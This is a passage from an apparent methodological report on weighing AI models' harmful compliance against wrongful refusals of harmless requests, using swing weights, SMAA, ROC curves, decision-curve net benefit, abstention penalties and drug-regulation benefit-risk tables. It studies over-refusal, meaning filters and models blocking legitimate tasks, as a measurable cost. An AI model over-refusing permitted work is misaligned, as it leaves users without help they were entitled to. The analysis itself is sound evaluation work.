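points of completed tasks per point of refusals. On the raw percentages, that corresponds to w ≈ 0.79, at which B has the highest score.

Adding the permissive setting F, which refuses 60% of harmful requests and completes 92% of harmless tasks, widens the swings to 39 points for refusals and 22 for completed tasks. Someone whose exchange rate between the two has not changed should now lower the score for completed tasks from 60 to about 15. People tend to adjust too little when a range changes, so a report that uses swing weights should print the ranges next to them.

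In the British procedure, officials and experts agree on the scores and weights in a workshop run by a specialist. They record any disagreement they can't resolve and later test whether it affects the result. The guidance rejects plain scoring and weighting for its "lack of transparency and objectivity". It allows swing weighting only to narrow a long list of options and requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

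Simpler methods of choosing weights are less reliable. According to *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020), people who state weights directly tend to give different ones when asked again. Asking them to compare every pair of criteria instead also exposes contradictory answers, but it takes longer. The seven criteria in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scoring scheme for financial uses of language models, would require 21 comparisons from each expert. Analysts can also calculate weights from the data without consulting anyone, but such weights may reflect how much the scores vary rather than how much the differences matter.

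### Equal weights are a choice too

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) call equal weighting a "neutral default" in *EmbodiedGovBench*, their proposed benchmark for testing whether robots stay under proper control. The benchmark sorts seven aspects of control into four groups that each count for 25% of the total, but this gives the aspects themselves unequal weights. Unauthorised use of the robot's abilities has a group to itself and so counts for 25%, while the other six aspects, which include recovery from failure and response to human override, average 12.5% each.

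Equal weights can also make safety count no more than any other domain. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) merge several specialised models into one and look for the mixture with the best average score in five domains: following instructions, mathematics, coding, translation and safety. On that average, a mixture that loses three points on safety and gains one point in each of the other domains counts as an improvement. This may be acceptable in a study of merging methods, but a company that chose a product this way would be treating a point of safety as equal to a point of translation.

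### Who could choose

A developer implicitly chooses an exchange rate when it decides which setting to release. If it releases B, and its preferences fit a weighted average, it values one point of refusals at between 1 and 4.7 points of completed tasks. At a lower rate it would have preferred C, and at a higher rate A. The developer knows the most about its tests and what its customers do, but it also stands to lose revenue from over-refusal. If it published the range, outsiders could challenge it.

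An independent evaluator can apply one set of weights to every company, but doesn't know what each reader needs. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single ranking based on users' votes can misrepresent people who want different things from a model. It proposes filling the top places so that no sizeable group would prefer a lower-ranked model to all the top ones. Readers can also set the weights themselves. Dynaboard, a system described in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), lets them do so for metrics such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency.

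Customers are good judges of usefulness because they know how a blocked task affects them, but they are worse at judging harm because the victims of malware or a scam are usually other people. Customers also dislike being refused. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to chatbots' safeguards, direct refusals consistently produced the most negative reactions. If customers alone set the weights, they would probably underweight harm to others.

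A regulator can represent those other people. Unlike a company, it is answerable to the public, and it can be required to explain its decisions. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) reports that the European Commission advises people who build indices to justify their weights on ethical, scientific or legal grounds and to test how much the weights affect the result. But a single official weight would suit neither a children's tutor nor a security firm. It might be better for a public body to set a minimum weight for safety and let buyers choose any weight above it.

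*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes combining weights submitted by seven groups, including regulators, affected communities, industry and academics. A formula sets how much each group's weights count, based partly on scores for the group's expertise and impact. This gives more people a say, but someone still has to choose the formula's coefficients, which moves the dispute from the weights themselves to how much each group should count.

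### What the public says

Surveys suggest that the public leans towards safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference appeared in every country, although it was not statistically significant in China. It was weaker among respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. Most people who build and test AI models probably belong to that group, so their instincts may be a poor guide to what the public wants.

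However, "safety" and "innovation" don't specify amounts, so the 12 points can't be converted into a weight. Many polls don't force a choice. Gallup, for example, found that Americans favour advancing AI development while also prioritising rules for safety and data security. An earlier experiment, *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), asked people to rate AI systems that did or did not satisfy seven ethical principles. Security, accuracy, fairness and privacy each received about 15% of the total weight. But those weights compare satisfying a principle with failing it, so they don't show how much accuracy people would give up for slightly more security.

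Health researchers have estimated how much of one feature people would give up for another by asking them to choose between services that differ in accuracy, price, waiting time and other features. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of such experiments, reports that people would pay an extra $0.08 to $0.26 for each 1% increase in an AI system's diagnostic accuracy. In one study that measured the trade-off in time instead of money, the figure was 0.7 minutes per 1%.

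Stated preferences may not match what people would do. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a choice experiment with Australian women, warns that its participants chose between services they were unlikely to be offered, and that the prices shown may have influenced how much they said they would pay. Preferences about harm also vary with who answers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people's demographic and psychological traits predicted how harmful they judged an AI-related example to be.

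Cancer screening also resembles the refusal problem, because a more sensitive system catches more cancers and raises more false alarms. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants clearly preferred extra false alarms to missed cancers. But a woman being screened faces both risks herself. When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user goes without help, while the person protected by a justified refusal may be a stranger.

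Nobody in these studies was asked how many blocked harmless requests they would accept for each harmful answer avoided. Researchers could ask this with the same methods, for example by having people choose between two systems. Compared with each other, system A blocks three more of every 100 harmful requests, and system B completes 14 more of every 100 harmless ones.

### Trying every weight

A report can also show the results for all the weights at once. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen introduced a method for this in 1998, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). The analyst defines the admissible weights, which may be all sets of non-negative numbers that add to 1. A computer draws many sets at random and ranks the options under each one. The report then gives the share of draws in which each option came first, second and so on. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco call this share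 the rank acceptability index in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023).

With only two metrics, the shares can be calculated exactly, because w is a single number between 0 and 1. B and C tie at w = 0.50, and A overtakes B where 3 points of refusals offset 14 points of completed tasks:

3w = 14(1 − w), so w = 14/17 ≈ 0.82.

C therefore ranks first when w is below 0.50, B between 0.50 and 0.82, and A above that. If every value of w is equally likely, each one's share of first places is the length of its interval. The same kind of calculation gives the other columns.

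| Setting | First | Second | Last | First, if w is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 10% | 67% | 35% |
| B | 32% | 28% | 0% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 7% | 29% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| E | 0% | 56% | 0% | 0% |

C comes first most often, but it comes last at 29% of the weights, while B never falls below third. If readers agree only that a point of refusals is worth at least as much as a point of completed tasks, C can no longer win, and B wins at almost two-thirds of the remaining weights. This modest assumption leaves two possible winners instead of three, and nobody has to choose an exact weight.

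No other setting dominates E, but E never comes first because it lies inside the convex hull. It comes second more often than any other setting, and a buyer with minimum requirements for both metrics may have good reason to choose it. Analysts can also run SMAA with other formulas, including ones in which an extra point is worth more at some parts of the scale than at others.

Campello and colleagues applied SMAA to the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries by AI capacity. Tortoise Media, which publishes the index, had set fixed weights according to how comprehensive its data were, and acknowledged that the weights were subjective. Campello and colleagues used the simulated rankings to compare countries in pairs and built a new overall ranking from the results. In the example here, that approach would leave B and C tied, because each beats the other for half of the weights.

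### The trouble with "equally likely"

The main objection to SMAA is that choosing the spread of weights is itself a value judgement. Arcidiacono and colleagues point out that analysts usually treat all the sampled weights as equally probable, although this need not be true. Few readers would consider it neutral to count w = 0.05 as heavily as w = 0.7, because that gives someone who hardly cares about harmful answers as much influence as someone who cares a good deal.

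The assumption that all weights are equally likely isn't well defined, because it depends on how the metrics are scaled. Suppose the analyst rescales both metrics so that the worst of the five settings gets 0 and the best gets 1, then treats every weight on the rescaled scores as equally likely. B now ranks first for 37% of the weights, A for 32% and C for 31%. B leads instead of C, although the data are the same and the analyst could describe both calculations as "all weights equally likely".

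The exchange rates at which the winner changes are the same on both scales. A report can therefore leave out the percentages and publish these switching points:

- C is best for a reader who would give up less than 1 point of completed tasks for an extra point of refusals.
- B is best for one who would give up between 1 and 4.7 points.
- A is best for one who would give up more than 4.7 points.

This requires no assumption about how common each opinion is. Readers can find their own place on the list and see which disagreements affect the choice. For example, two people whose rates are 1.5 and 4 disagree a lot about the value of safety, but both should choose B.

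Switching points are only as precise as the measurements behind them. If the developer tested each setting on separate sets of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the 95% interval for the first switching point would run from about 0.3 to 2.5. A reader whose rate is 1.5 could not be sure that B was better than C. The report should give these intervals, or use the version of SMAA that draws the scores at random as well as the weights.

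Switching points are also harder to present with more metrics. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (Corrente, Figueira and Greco, 2013) describes earlier work on stability intervals, the ranges within which the weights can move without changing the ranking. A single line can show all of these ranges for two metrics, but with seven, changing one weight affects how far the others can move, and no simple chart shows every combination. SMAA is more useful with that many metrics, provided the report states which weights were allowed and how they were distributed. SMAA can also give each option's central weights, the average of the weights that rank it first. For B, the central value of w is 0.66.

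### Sensitivity checks in practice

Many benchmarks keep a single set of weights and test whether the ranking holds when the weights change. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 models on financial tasks by the simple average of nine metrics. The paper notes that this gave 67% of the weight to the six metrics scored by another language model and 33% to the three calculated by formula. It then dropped each metric in turn and ranked the models again.

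Five of the nine removals left the ranking unchanged, and the other four each swapped only one of the 78 pairs that the thirteen models form. The top three models stayed the same every time. The lowest value of Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they match, was 0.974. Giving the two families of metrics equal weight also swapped only one pair, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, whose original scores were 0.585 and 0.589.

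This is good evidence that no single metric drives the ranking, but the test is mild, since removing one of the nine metrics raises the weight of each of the others only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Qwen-3.5-9B came last overall, yet it had perfect scores for taking few steps and avoiding repeated work because it did so little. If those two metrics had received all the weight, it would have come first. Nobody would defend such weights, so anyone who calls a ranking robust should state which weights were tried.

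*StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on running a store, tried larger changes. Its standard formula gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. A second formula raises reliability to 40% and lowers business results to 50%, and a third counts only business results. The top four models and the bottom one kept their places under all three. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped places under the second formula, and the published scores imply that the swap happens when reliability's weight reaches about 31%.

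DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best business results, and its totals under the different formulas imply that it was also the most reliable model, at about 0.85. It stayed first because shifting weight between two metrics cannot displace a model that leads on both. A stable ranking may therefore mean only that one model leads on both metrics, so it offers little reassurance that rankings would be stable when some models are safer but less useful than their rivals.

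Other checks have found less stability. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models led under every formula tried, but their order changed. Gemma-3-27B ranked first when the score used only one component, and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked first under the published formula. The paper calls the order of the top three an artefact of the weights, which is more useful to a reader than a general statement that the results are robust.

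Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, randomly reweighted the six tests in a public leaderboard of 4,576 open models, and the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. Two of the six tests ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so equal weights counted much the same skill twice. With thousands of models, the leaderboard also had many more models close to first place than *FinTrace* did.

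Qin and colleagues recommend ranking systems under at least three sets of weights and flagging every reversal. For a report on safety and usefulness, one set should favour safety and another usefulness, each strongly enough to represent real opinions, and the developer should fix all the sets before seeing the results. For systems A to E, weights of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 would all rank B first, while 0.4, 0.65 and 0.9 would produce three different winners.

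## How can a report show a trade-off when the cut-off can be moved?

Many filters give each request a suspicion score and block it if the score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A report that gives a single pair of block rates, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones, describes the filter at only one cut-off, which the developer can quickly change. Readers also need the block rates at other cut-offs.

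### The ROC curve

The usual chart for this trade-off is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The developer runs the filter on labelled requests, tries every cut-off, and plots the share of harmful requests blocked against the share of harmless requests blocked. The curve runs from the cut-off that blocks nothing to the one that blocks everything. A good filter's curve rises steeply at first, because the filter can block most harmful requests while blocking few harmless ones.

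Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Filter X blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Filter Y blocks 98 harmful requests and 3,000 harmless ones. X and Y could be rival products or one product at two cut-offs. On a ROC chart, X would be at 90% of harmful requests blocked and 0.5% of harmless ones, and Y at 98% and 3.0%, so neither is better on both measures.

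Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. But the area includes cut-offs that nobody would use, such as those that block half of all harmless requests. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) add in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the weight the area gives to each kind of error depends on the model's own scores.

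Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is worse still for this purpose. It gives a blocked harmless request the same weight as a harmful answer, so it is 97.00% for Y, 99.49% for X and 99.90% for no filter. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was still the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them.

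### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis makes explicit how bad one error is compared with the other. Medical statisticians developed it to judge whether a prediction model helps doctors decide whom to treat, but the same arithmetic works just as well for deciding what to block.

Let k be the number of wrongly blocked requests that a reader considers as bad as one harmful answer. If a request has a probability q of being harmful, answering it has an expected cost of q harmful answers, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q)/k. The reader is indifferent when these are equal, which happens when q is

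t = 1/(1 + k).

For example, if k = 9, t is 0.1. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as accepting nine false alarms for each true one. Statisticians usually call t a threshold, but it expresses one reader's values and is not an acceptance threshold.

The net benefit of a filter is then

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

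where TP (true positives) is the number of harmful requests blocked, FP (false positives) is the number of harmless requests blocked, and N is the total number of requests. Because t/(1 − t) equals 1/k, the second term converts wrongful blocks into an equivalent number of harmful answers. The table gives the result per 100,000 requests. At k = 100, for instance, X scores 90 − 500/100 = 85, which is as good as preventing 85 harmful answers without blocking anything by mistake.

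| k | t | Block nothing | Filter X | Filter Y | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −410 | −2,902 | −99,800 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0 | 40 | −202 | −9,890 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0 | 85 | 68 | −899 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0 | 89.5 | 95 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0 | 90 | 98 | 99 |

X is better than no filter once k exceeds 500/90, or about 5.6. Y blocks eight more harmful requests than X and 2,500 more harmless ones, so it is better than X once k exceeds 312.5. Blocking everything would catch the last two harmful requests but also block 96,900 more harmless ones, so it is better than Y only if k exceeds 48,450. Someone who puts k at 20 and someone who puts it at 200 should therefore both choose X.

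Readers unfamiliar with net benefit can use a quicker check. *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a filter is better than blocking nothing when its precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, exceeds t. X's precision is 90/590, or 15.3%, and Y's is 3.2%. A filter is better than blocking everything when the share of harmful requests among those it lets through is below t. For Y, that share is 2 in 96,902.

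### Scores that are not probabilities

A decision curve plots net benefit against t, with extra lines for blocking everything and blocking nothing. In the standard version, the cut-off equals t, so at t = 5% the filter blocks every request it scores as at least 5% likely to be harmful. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the requests scored at 5% turn out to be harmful, but a suspicion score may not behave like a probability.

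Suppose a developer sets k to 20, which makes t about 4.8%, and uses t as the cut-off. If the filter overestimates the risk of ordinary requests, this cut-off might produce Y's results. Y's precision is below 4.8%, and its net benefit would be 98 − 3,000/20 = −52, so the service would be better off without the filter. With a higher cut-off, the same filter might produce X's results and a net benefit of 65, so a report that showed only Y's results would make a useful filter look harmful.

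Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second curve, the upper envelope, which shows the best net benefit that any cut-off could achieve at each t. The gap between the two curves is the net benefit the developer could gain by recalibrating the scores. A developer that can choose its cut-off by testing should care mainly about the envelope. The envelope contains only cut-offs on the convex hull of the ROC curve, so a cut-off inside the hull never has the highest net benefit, whatever k is, just as setting E never did. As with a frontier, the developer should retest the chosen cut-offs on fresh requests.

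### How common harmful requests are

The ROC curve doesn't depend on the share of requests that are harmful, but the net benefit does. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Y is better than X whenever k is above 0.31, so anyone who thinks a harmful answer is at least as bad as a wrongful block would choose Y. In the service described above, where one request in 1,000 is harmful, Y is better only when k is above 312.5, even though each filter's block rates are the same as on the test.

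For any two positions of a cut-off, the k at which the stricter one becomes better is

(extra share of harmless requests blocked ÷ extra share of harmful requests blocked) × (1 − π)/π,

where π is the share of all requests that are harmful. The same calculation applies to settings A and B from the earlier example. Moving from B to A avoids 3 percentage points of harmful compliance and loses 14 points of completed tasks.

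| Share of requests that are harmful | Tasks lost per harmful answer avoided, moving from B to A | k above which Y is better than X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4.7 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10 | 42 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 462 | 31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,662 | 312.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,662 | 3,128 |

Few people who saw only "3 points against 14" would guess that A wrongly refuses 4,662 more harmless tasks than B for each harmful answer it avoids. But that figure assumes that ordinary harmless requests are refused as often as those in the test, and testers often pick harmless requests because they look dangerous. If A's wrongful refusal rate on everyday requests were only 1 point higher than B's, the figure would be 333. Developers should also measure wrongful refusals on a random sample of ordinary traffic, and use that rate when they scale the results up to ordinary traffic.

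That sample has to be large, because any error in the rate is multiplied by nearly all of the traffic. If X blocked 3 of 500 harmless prompts, the 95% interval for its wrongful block rate would run from about 0.2% to 1.7%. Over 99,900 harmless requests, that means about 200 to 1,750 wrongful blocks, and the k at which X starts to be worth having could be anywhere from 2 to 19. Hoessly recommends showing this kind of uncertainty on the decision curve with bootstrap bands.

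Finding π is also difficult. Outsiders cannot see a company's traffic, so they depend on the company to publish an estimate. The company can't get one by counting what its filter flags, because X flags 590 requests per 100,000, nearly six times the true number of harmful ones. People would have to label a random sample by hand, and a sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about ten harmful ones. The 95% interval for the true rate would then be roughly 5 to 18 per 10,000.

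π can also change. Millard and colleagues assume that it is the same in testing and in use, which they consider reasonable when, say, a hospital model is trained and used on the same population. But people who want malware can move to another service or send many more attempts after a refusal, so changing the cut-off may alter π. A sensible report would give the two block rates and the results for several values of π, as in the table, and mark the developer's own estimate if there is one.

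### Answering or admitting ignorance

A model faces a similar choice when it is unsure of a fact. It can answer and risk being wrong, or it can say that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs p points and an abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability q expects

q − (1 − q)p

from answering, so answering pays when q exceeds p/(1 + p). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With p = 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% confident, and with p = 9 when it is more than 90% confident. Here p does the work that k did for filters.

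Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set p at 1 for Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. The score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions,

so partly correct answers and abstentions count for nothing either way. The models answer without search or other tools, after an instruction to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though in practice every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

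They also report accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined, so it measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

The newest hallucination rates for OpenAI's models are high. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

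A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The published scores imply that Opus 5.5 got about 65% of all questions right and 17% wrong, so about one in five of its answers was wrong. Carbon got 58% right and 4–5% wrong, and Argon got 48% right and about 2% wrong. These figures are enough to recalculate the ranking for other penalties. The column for p = 1 gives the published scores, and the other columns are estimates from rounded numbers.

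| Model | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 3 | p = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus is the best of the three when p is below about 0.6, a penalty that might suit someone brainstorming quiz questions. Carbon leads from there until p reaches 4 or 5, and Argon leads after that. Once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 23 times the credit for a right one, answering nothing scores better than using any of them. A single net score hides these changes in ranking, but anyone can work them out if the tester also publishes the shares of right and wrong answers.

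The table holds each model's behaviour fixed, which may be unfair to Opus. Testers told the models that a wrong answer was worse than none, but not how much worse. A model given p = 9 in its prompt might abstain far more often. Testers could check this by stating the penalty in the prompt and repeating the test at several values. This would trace a curve for each model, just as moving the cut-off does for a filter.

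Training can also improve the whole curve. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. Those results came from an older set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

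### Which values of t to show

Statisticians disagree about how much of the curve to report. Some average over every possible t. The Brier score, for example, equals the average loss from a model's errors when all values of t from 0 to 1 count equally, if the user sets the cut-off at t each time. According to Flores and colleagues, Assel and others argued in 2017 that this gives weight to values no doctor would consider plausible. Assel and colleagues preferred to compare net benefit at a few realistic values, such as 5%, 10% and 20%.

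The objection is even stronger for the filters. In half of the range from 0 to 1, k is below 1, which means that a blocked harmless request counts as worse than a harmful answer. Having no filter is the best option over about 85% of the range. Y or blocking everything is best only in the first 0.3%, so the choice between X and Y would be too close to the left-hand edge of an ordinary chart to see.

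As a compromise, Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible interval, such as 5% to 20%. They offer versions of the Brier score and of log loss, another common measure, that do this. The Brier score spreads weight evenly over t, whereas log loss spreads it evenly over the logarithm of t/(1 − t) and so gives more weight to extreme values of t.

Choosing an interval for the cut-off helps, but the share of it over which one filter is better still depends on the scale. Suppose everyone agrees that k is between 50 and 1,000. Y is the better filter over 12% of that interval in equal steps of t, 39% in equal steps of the logarithm of k, and 72% in equal steps of k. Weights that are supposedly "equally likely" raise the same difficulty. Millard and colleagues also warn against averaging net benefit across values of t except under specific assumptions, although net benefit is a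 sound way to compare models at any one value.

The average seems to add little to a report on safeguards. As with weights, the interval and the switching point are enough: "k between 50 and 1,000; X is better up to 312.5 and Y above it." A developer that doesn't fix the interval in advance could choose 50 to 300, where X is always better, and present the question as settled.

### One k for many harms

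Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when t isn't tied to the real harms and benefits of a particular decision. Doctors can at least compare a missed cancer with an unnecessary biopsy in the same kind of patient. But no single k suits all of a chatbot's harmful answers, which range from an insulting poem to instructions for making a nerve agent.

The average also depends on which harmful requests a filter misses. Y blocks eight that X lets through. Few people would accept 2,500 wrongful blocks to stop eight attempts to write spam, but many would if one of the eight were a serious attempt to make a biological weapon. Developers can account for this by calculating net benefit separately for each category of harm, with its own counts and k. Wrongful blocks also vary in severity, since a nurse who asks about a lethal dose and gets no answer may lose more than someone whose joke is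 refused.

Net benefit also treats each decision as independent, so the harms add up. Flores and colleagues distinguish this from cases where a fixed capacity links the decisions. If staff must review every blocked request and can handle 600 per 100,000 requests, they can review all of X's 590 blocks but not all of Y's 3,098, whatever k is. The useful measure is then the number of harmful requests among the 600 with the highest scores.

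Two filters can have the same net benefit and very different effects. At k = 312.5, X and Y both have a net benefit of 88.4, but Y turns away six times as many legitimate users. A report should therefore state how many harmful and how many harmless requests each filter blocks next to any net benefit.

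## How do medicine and safety engineering report benefit against harm?

Drug regulators approve and refuse products every month without a fixed number like the probability that aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures. EU law requires them to refuse a medicine if its benefit-risk balance is unfavourable or the evidence that it works is too weak. A European Medicines Agency (EMA) report on methods quotes a 1998 complaint by an international council of medical organisations that nobody had a tested formula for combining benefit and risk in one figure. Regulators have since put much of their effort into presenting benefits and risks clearly and explaining their decisions in words.

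### The effects table

When the EMA's scientific committee recommended the cancer drug docetaxel in 1995, its members agreed that the application contained "sufficient clinical data to support clinical safety and efficacy". *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table* (Kouroumalis, 2017) used this statement as a starting point for describing how the agency's reports had changed. A patient could not learn from the statement how many people the drug had helped or harmed. Anthropic's verdict that Sonnet 5 "poses very low alignment risk" has the same weakness.

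The effects table gives readers more to check. According to the EMA, it lists all the favourable and unfavourable effects that the assessors think influence the benefit-risk balance, with a definition and unit for each. Other columns give the results for the treatment and control groups, the uncertainties and the strength of the evidence. The EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) reports on a pilot of the table. The project was meant to make the agency's decisions more transparent and its reasons easier to communicate. In earlier field tests, the EMA had also used such tables to record the upper and lower limits of each scale, which swing weighting requires.

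The table has no row for a total. EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014) separates description from judgement. The agency's committee first describes the benefits and risks impartially, including the uncertainties, and then judges how much each effect matters and whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so a reader can accept the description but reject the judgement.

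### The FDA's framework

The US Food and Drug Administration relies more on prose. All drugs can have adverse effects, so the agency treats a drug as safe only if its benefits outweigh its risks. Its *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out a four-row grid. The right-hand column below suggests a counterpart for AI.

| Row | What the FDA considers | Nearest question about an AI model |
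|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How serious the disease is and whom it affects | What do people need the model for? |
| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, and their harms | What can they already use instead? |
| Benefit | Size and duration of the effect, and who gains most | Which tasks does it do better, and for whom? |
| Risk and risk management | Severity, likelihood and reversibility of harm, and whether precautions will work | What harm can it do, and do the safeguards hold? |

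For each row, reviewers record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then weigh everything together in a final entry.

The first two rows show why the FDA can do without a cut-off. The agency may accept a serious risk from a drug for people whom no other treatment helps, and reject the same risk in a preventive medicine for healthy people. Most AI reports compare a model with its predecessor but don't discuss the rough equivalent of the second row, which is what users would lose by keeping the older model.

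The FDA also has options between approval and refusal. It can limit a drug to the patients who benefit most, approve a lower dose, require warnings or order further studies. But it judges the intended patients as a group and may refuse a drug that some of them would choose to take.

The FDA's assessment of opioid painkillers is the closest parallel to AI misuse. It counts the risks of misuse, addiction and accidental exposure among other people as well as patients. Medicine therefore has some experience of weighing benefit to a user against harm to other people, although this is unusual.

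### Harms in as much detail as benefits

A regulator can fill in the unfavourable rows only if the people running trials have recorded and published the harms, and often they have not. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, added an extension on harms in 2004, but in reviews of 522 trials, the share that reported a given item from the extension ranged from 9% to 69%.

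Part of the problem is that researchers usually design trials, including the number of patients, around the hoped-for benefit. The 2022 version of the CONSORT harms guideline therefore adds harms to the existing items on objectives, outcomes, statistical methods and results, so that trial reports must give the same details for harms as for benefits. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues revised the main CONSORT guideline in 2025 (*CONSORT 2025 editable checklist*).

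Junqueira and colleagues also advise authors to use the term "harms" and not to call a treatment "safe", because "safe" can suggest that it causes no harm or that somebody has already judged its harms acceptable. By that standard, "carried out 7.63% of malicious requests" is better than "92.37% safe".

They illustrate good reporting with a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, against a placebo. Its table of harms resembles the unfavourable half of an effects table. These are seven of its 17 rows, with the differences converted to patients per 1,000:

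| Harm | Albiglutide (4,717 patients) | Placebo (4,715 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) | Difference per 1,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 31 | 55 | 0.56 (0.36 to 0.87) | −5 (−9 to −1) |
| Injection site reactions | 86 | 29 | 2.96 (1.95 to 4.51) | +12 (+7 to +16) |
| Liver enzyme at least 5 times the normal limit | 6 | 17 | 0.35 (0.14 to 0.89) | −2 (−5 to 0) |
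| Pancreatitis | 10 | 7 | 1.43 (0.54 to 3.75) | +1 (−1 to +2) |
| Thyroid cancer | 0 | 0 | Cannot be calculated | 0 (−1 to +1) |
| Pneumonia | 121 | 138 | 0.95 (0.75 to 1.20) | −4 (−10 to +3) |
| Renal impairment | 279 | 319 | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.02) | −9 (−19 to +1) |

Severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) was 44% less common with albiglutide, a difference of five patients in 1,000. CONSORT recommends reporting both the relative reduction and the absolute difference. Junqueira and colleagues prefer the absolute difference for rare events because a ratio can exaggerate the effect. Readers of the Claude Code results for Sonnet 5 need both figures for the same reason.

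Injection site reactions almost tripled, an increase of 12 per 1,000. This is the clearest harm in the table, though probably one of the least serious. The fall in very high liver enzyme readings is less convincing. The confidence interval for its relative risk excludes 1, but among 17 harms we would expect about one such result by chance.

The pancreatitis result is inconclusive. Albiglutide might halve the risk or nearly quadruple it, but even the worst case within the interval is only about two extra patients per 1,000. Nobody in either group had thyroid cancer, which makes an increase of much more than one in 1,000 during the trial unlikely but doesn't rule out cancers that take longer to develop. Pneumonia and renal impairment each affected fewer patients on albiglutide, but both intervals are compatible with no difference.

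### Merged and switched outcomes

A composite endpoint counts a patient who has any one of several events. Researchers like it because more events make a difference easier to detect, but it can hide what happened to each outcome. Suppose someone combined injection site reactions, pneumonia and renal impairment in the albiglutide trial. If no patient had more than one of them, the totals would be

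86 + 121 + 279 = 486 with albiglutide, and 29 + 138 + 319 = 486 with placebo.

The combined endpoint would show no difference, even though injection site reactions had tripled. Grouping can be helpful when events share a biological cause, but Junqueira and colleagues warn that it also lets researchers hide a serious harm among milder ones, such as bleeding among bruises. They ask authors to explain how they grouped events and whether they chose the groups in advance. A harmful-compliance rate that pools requests for spam with requests for nerve agents has the same defect.

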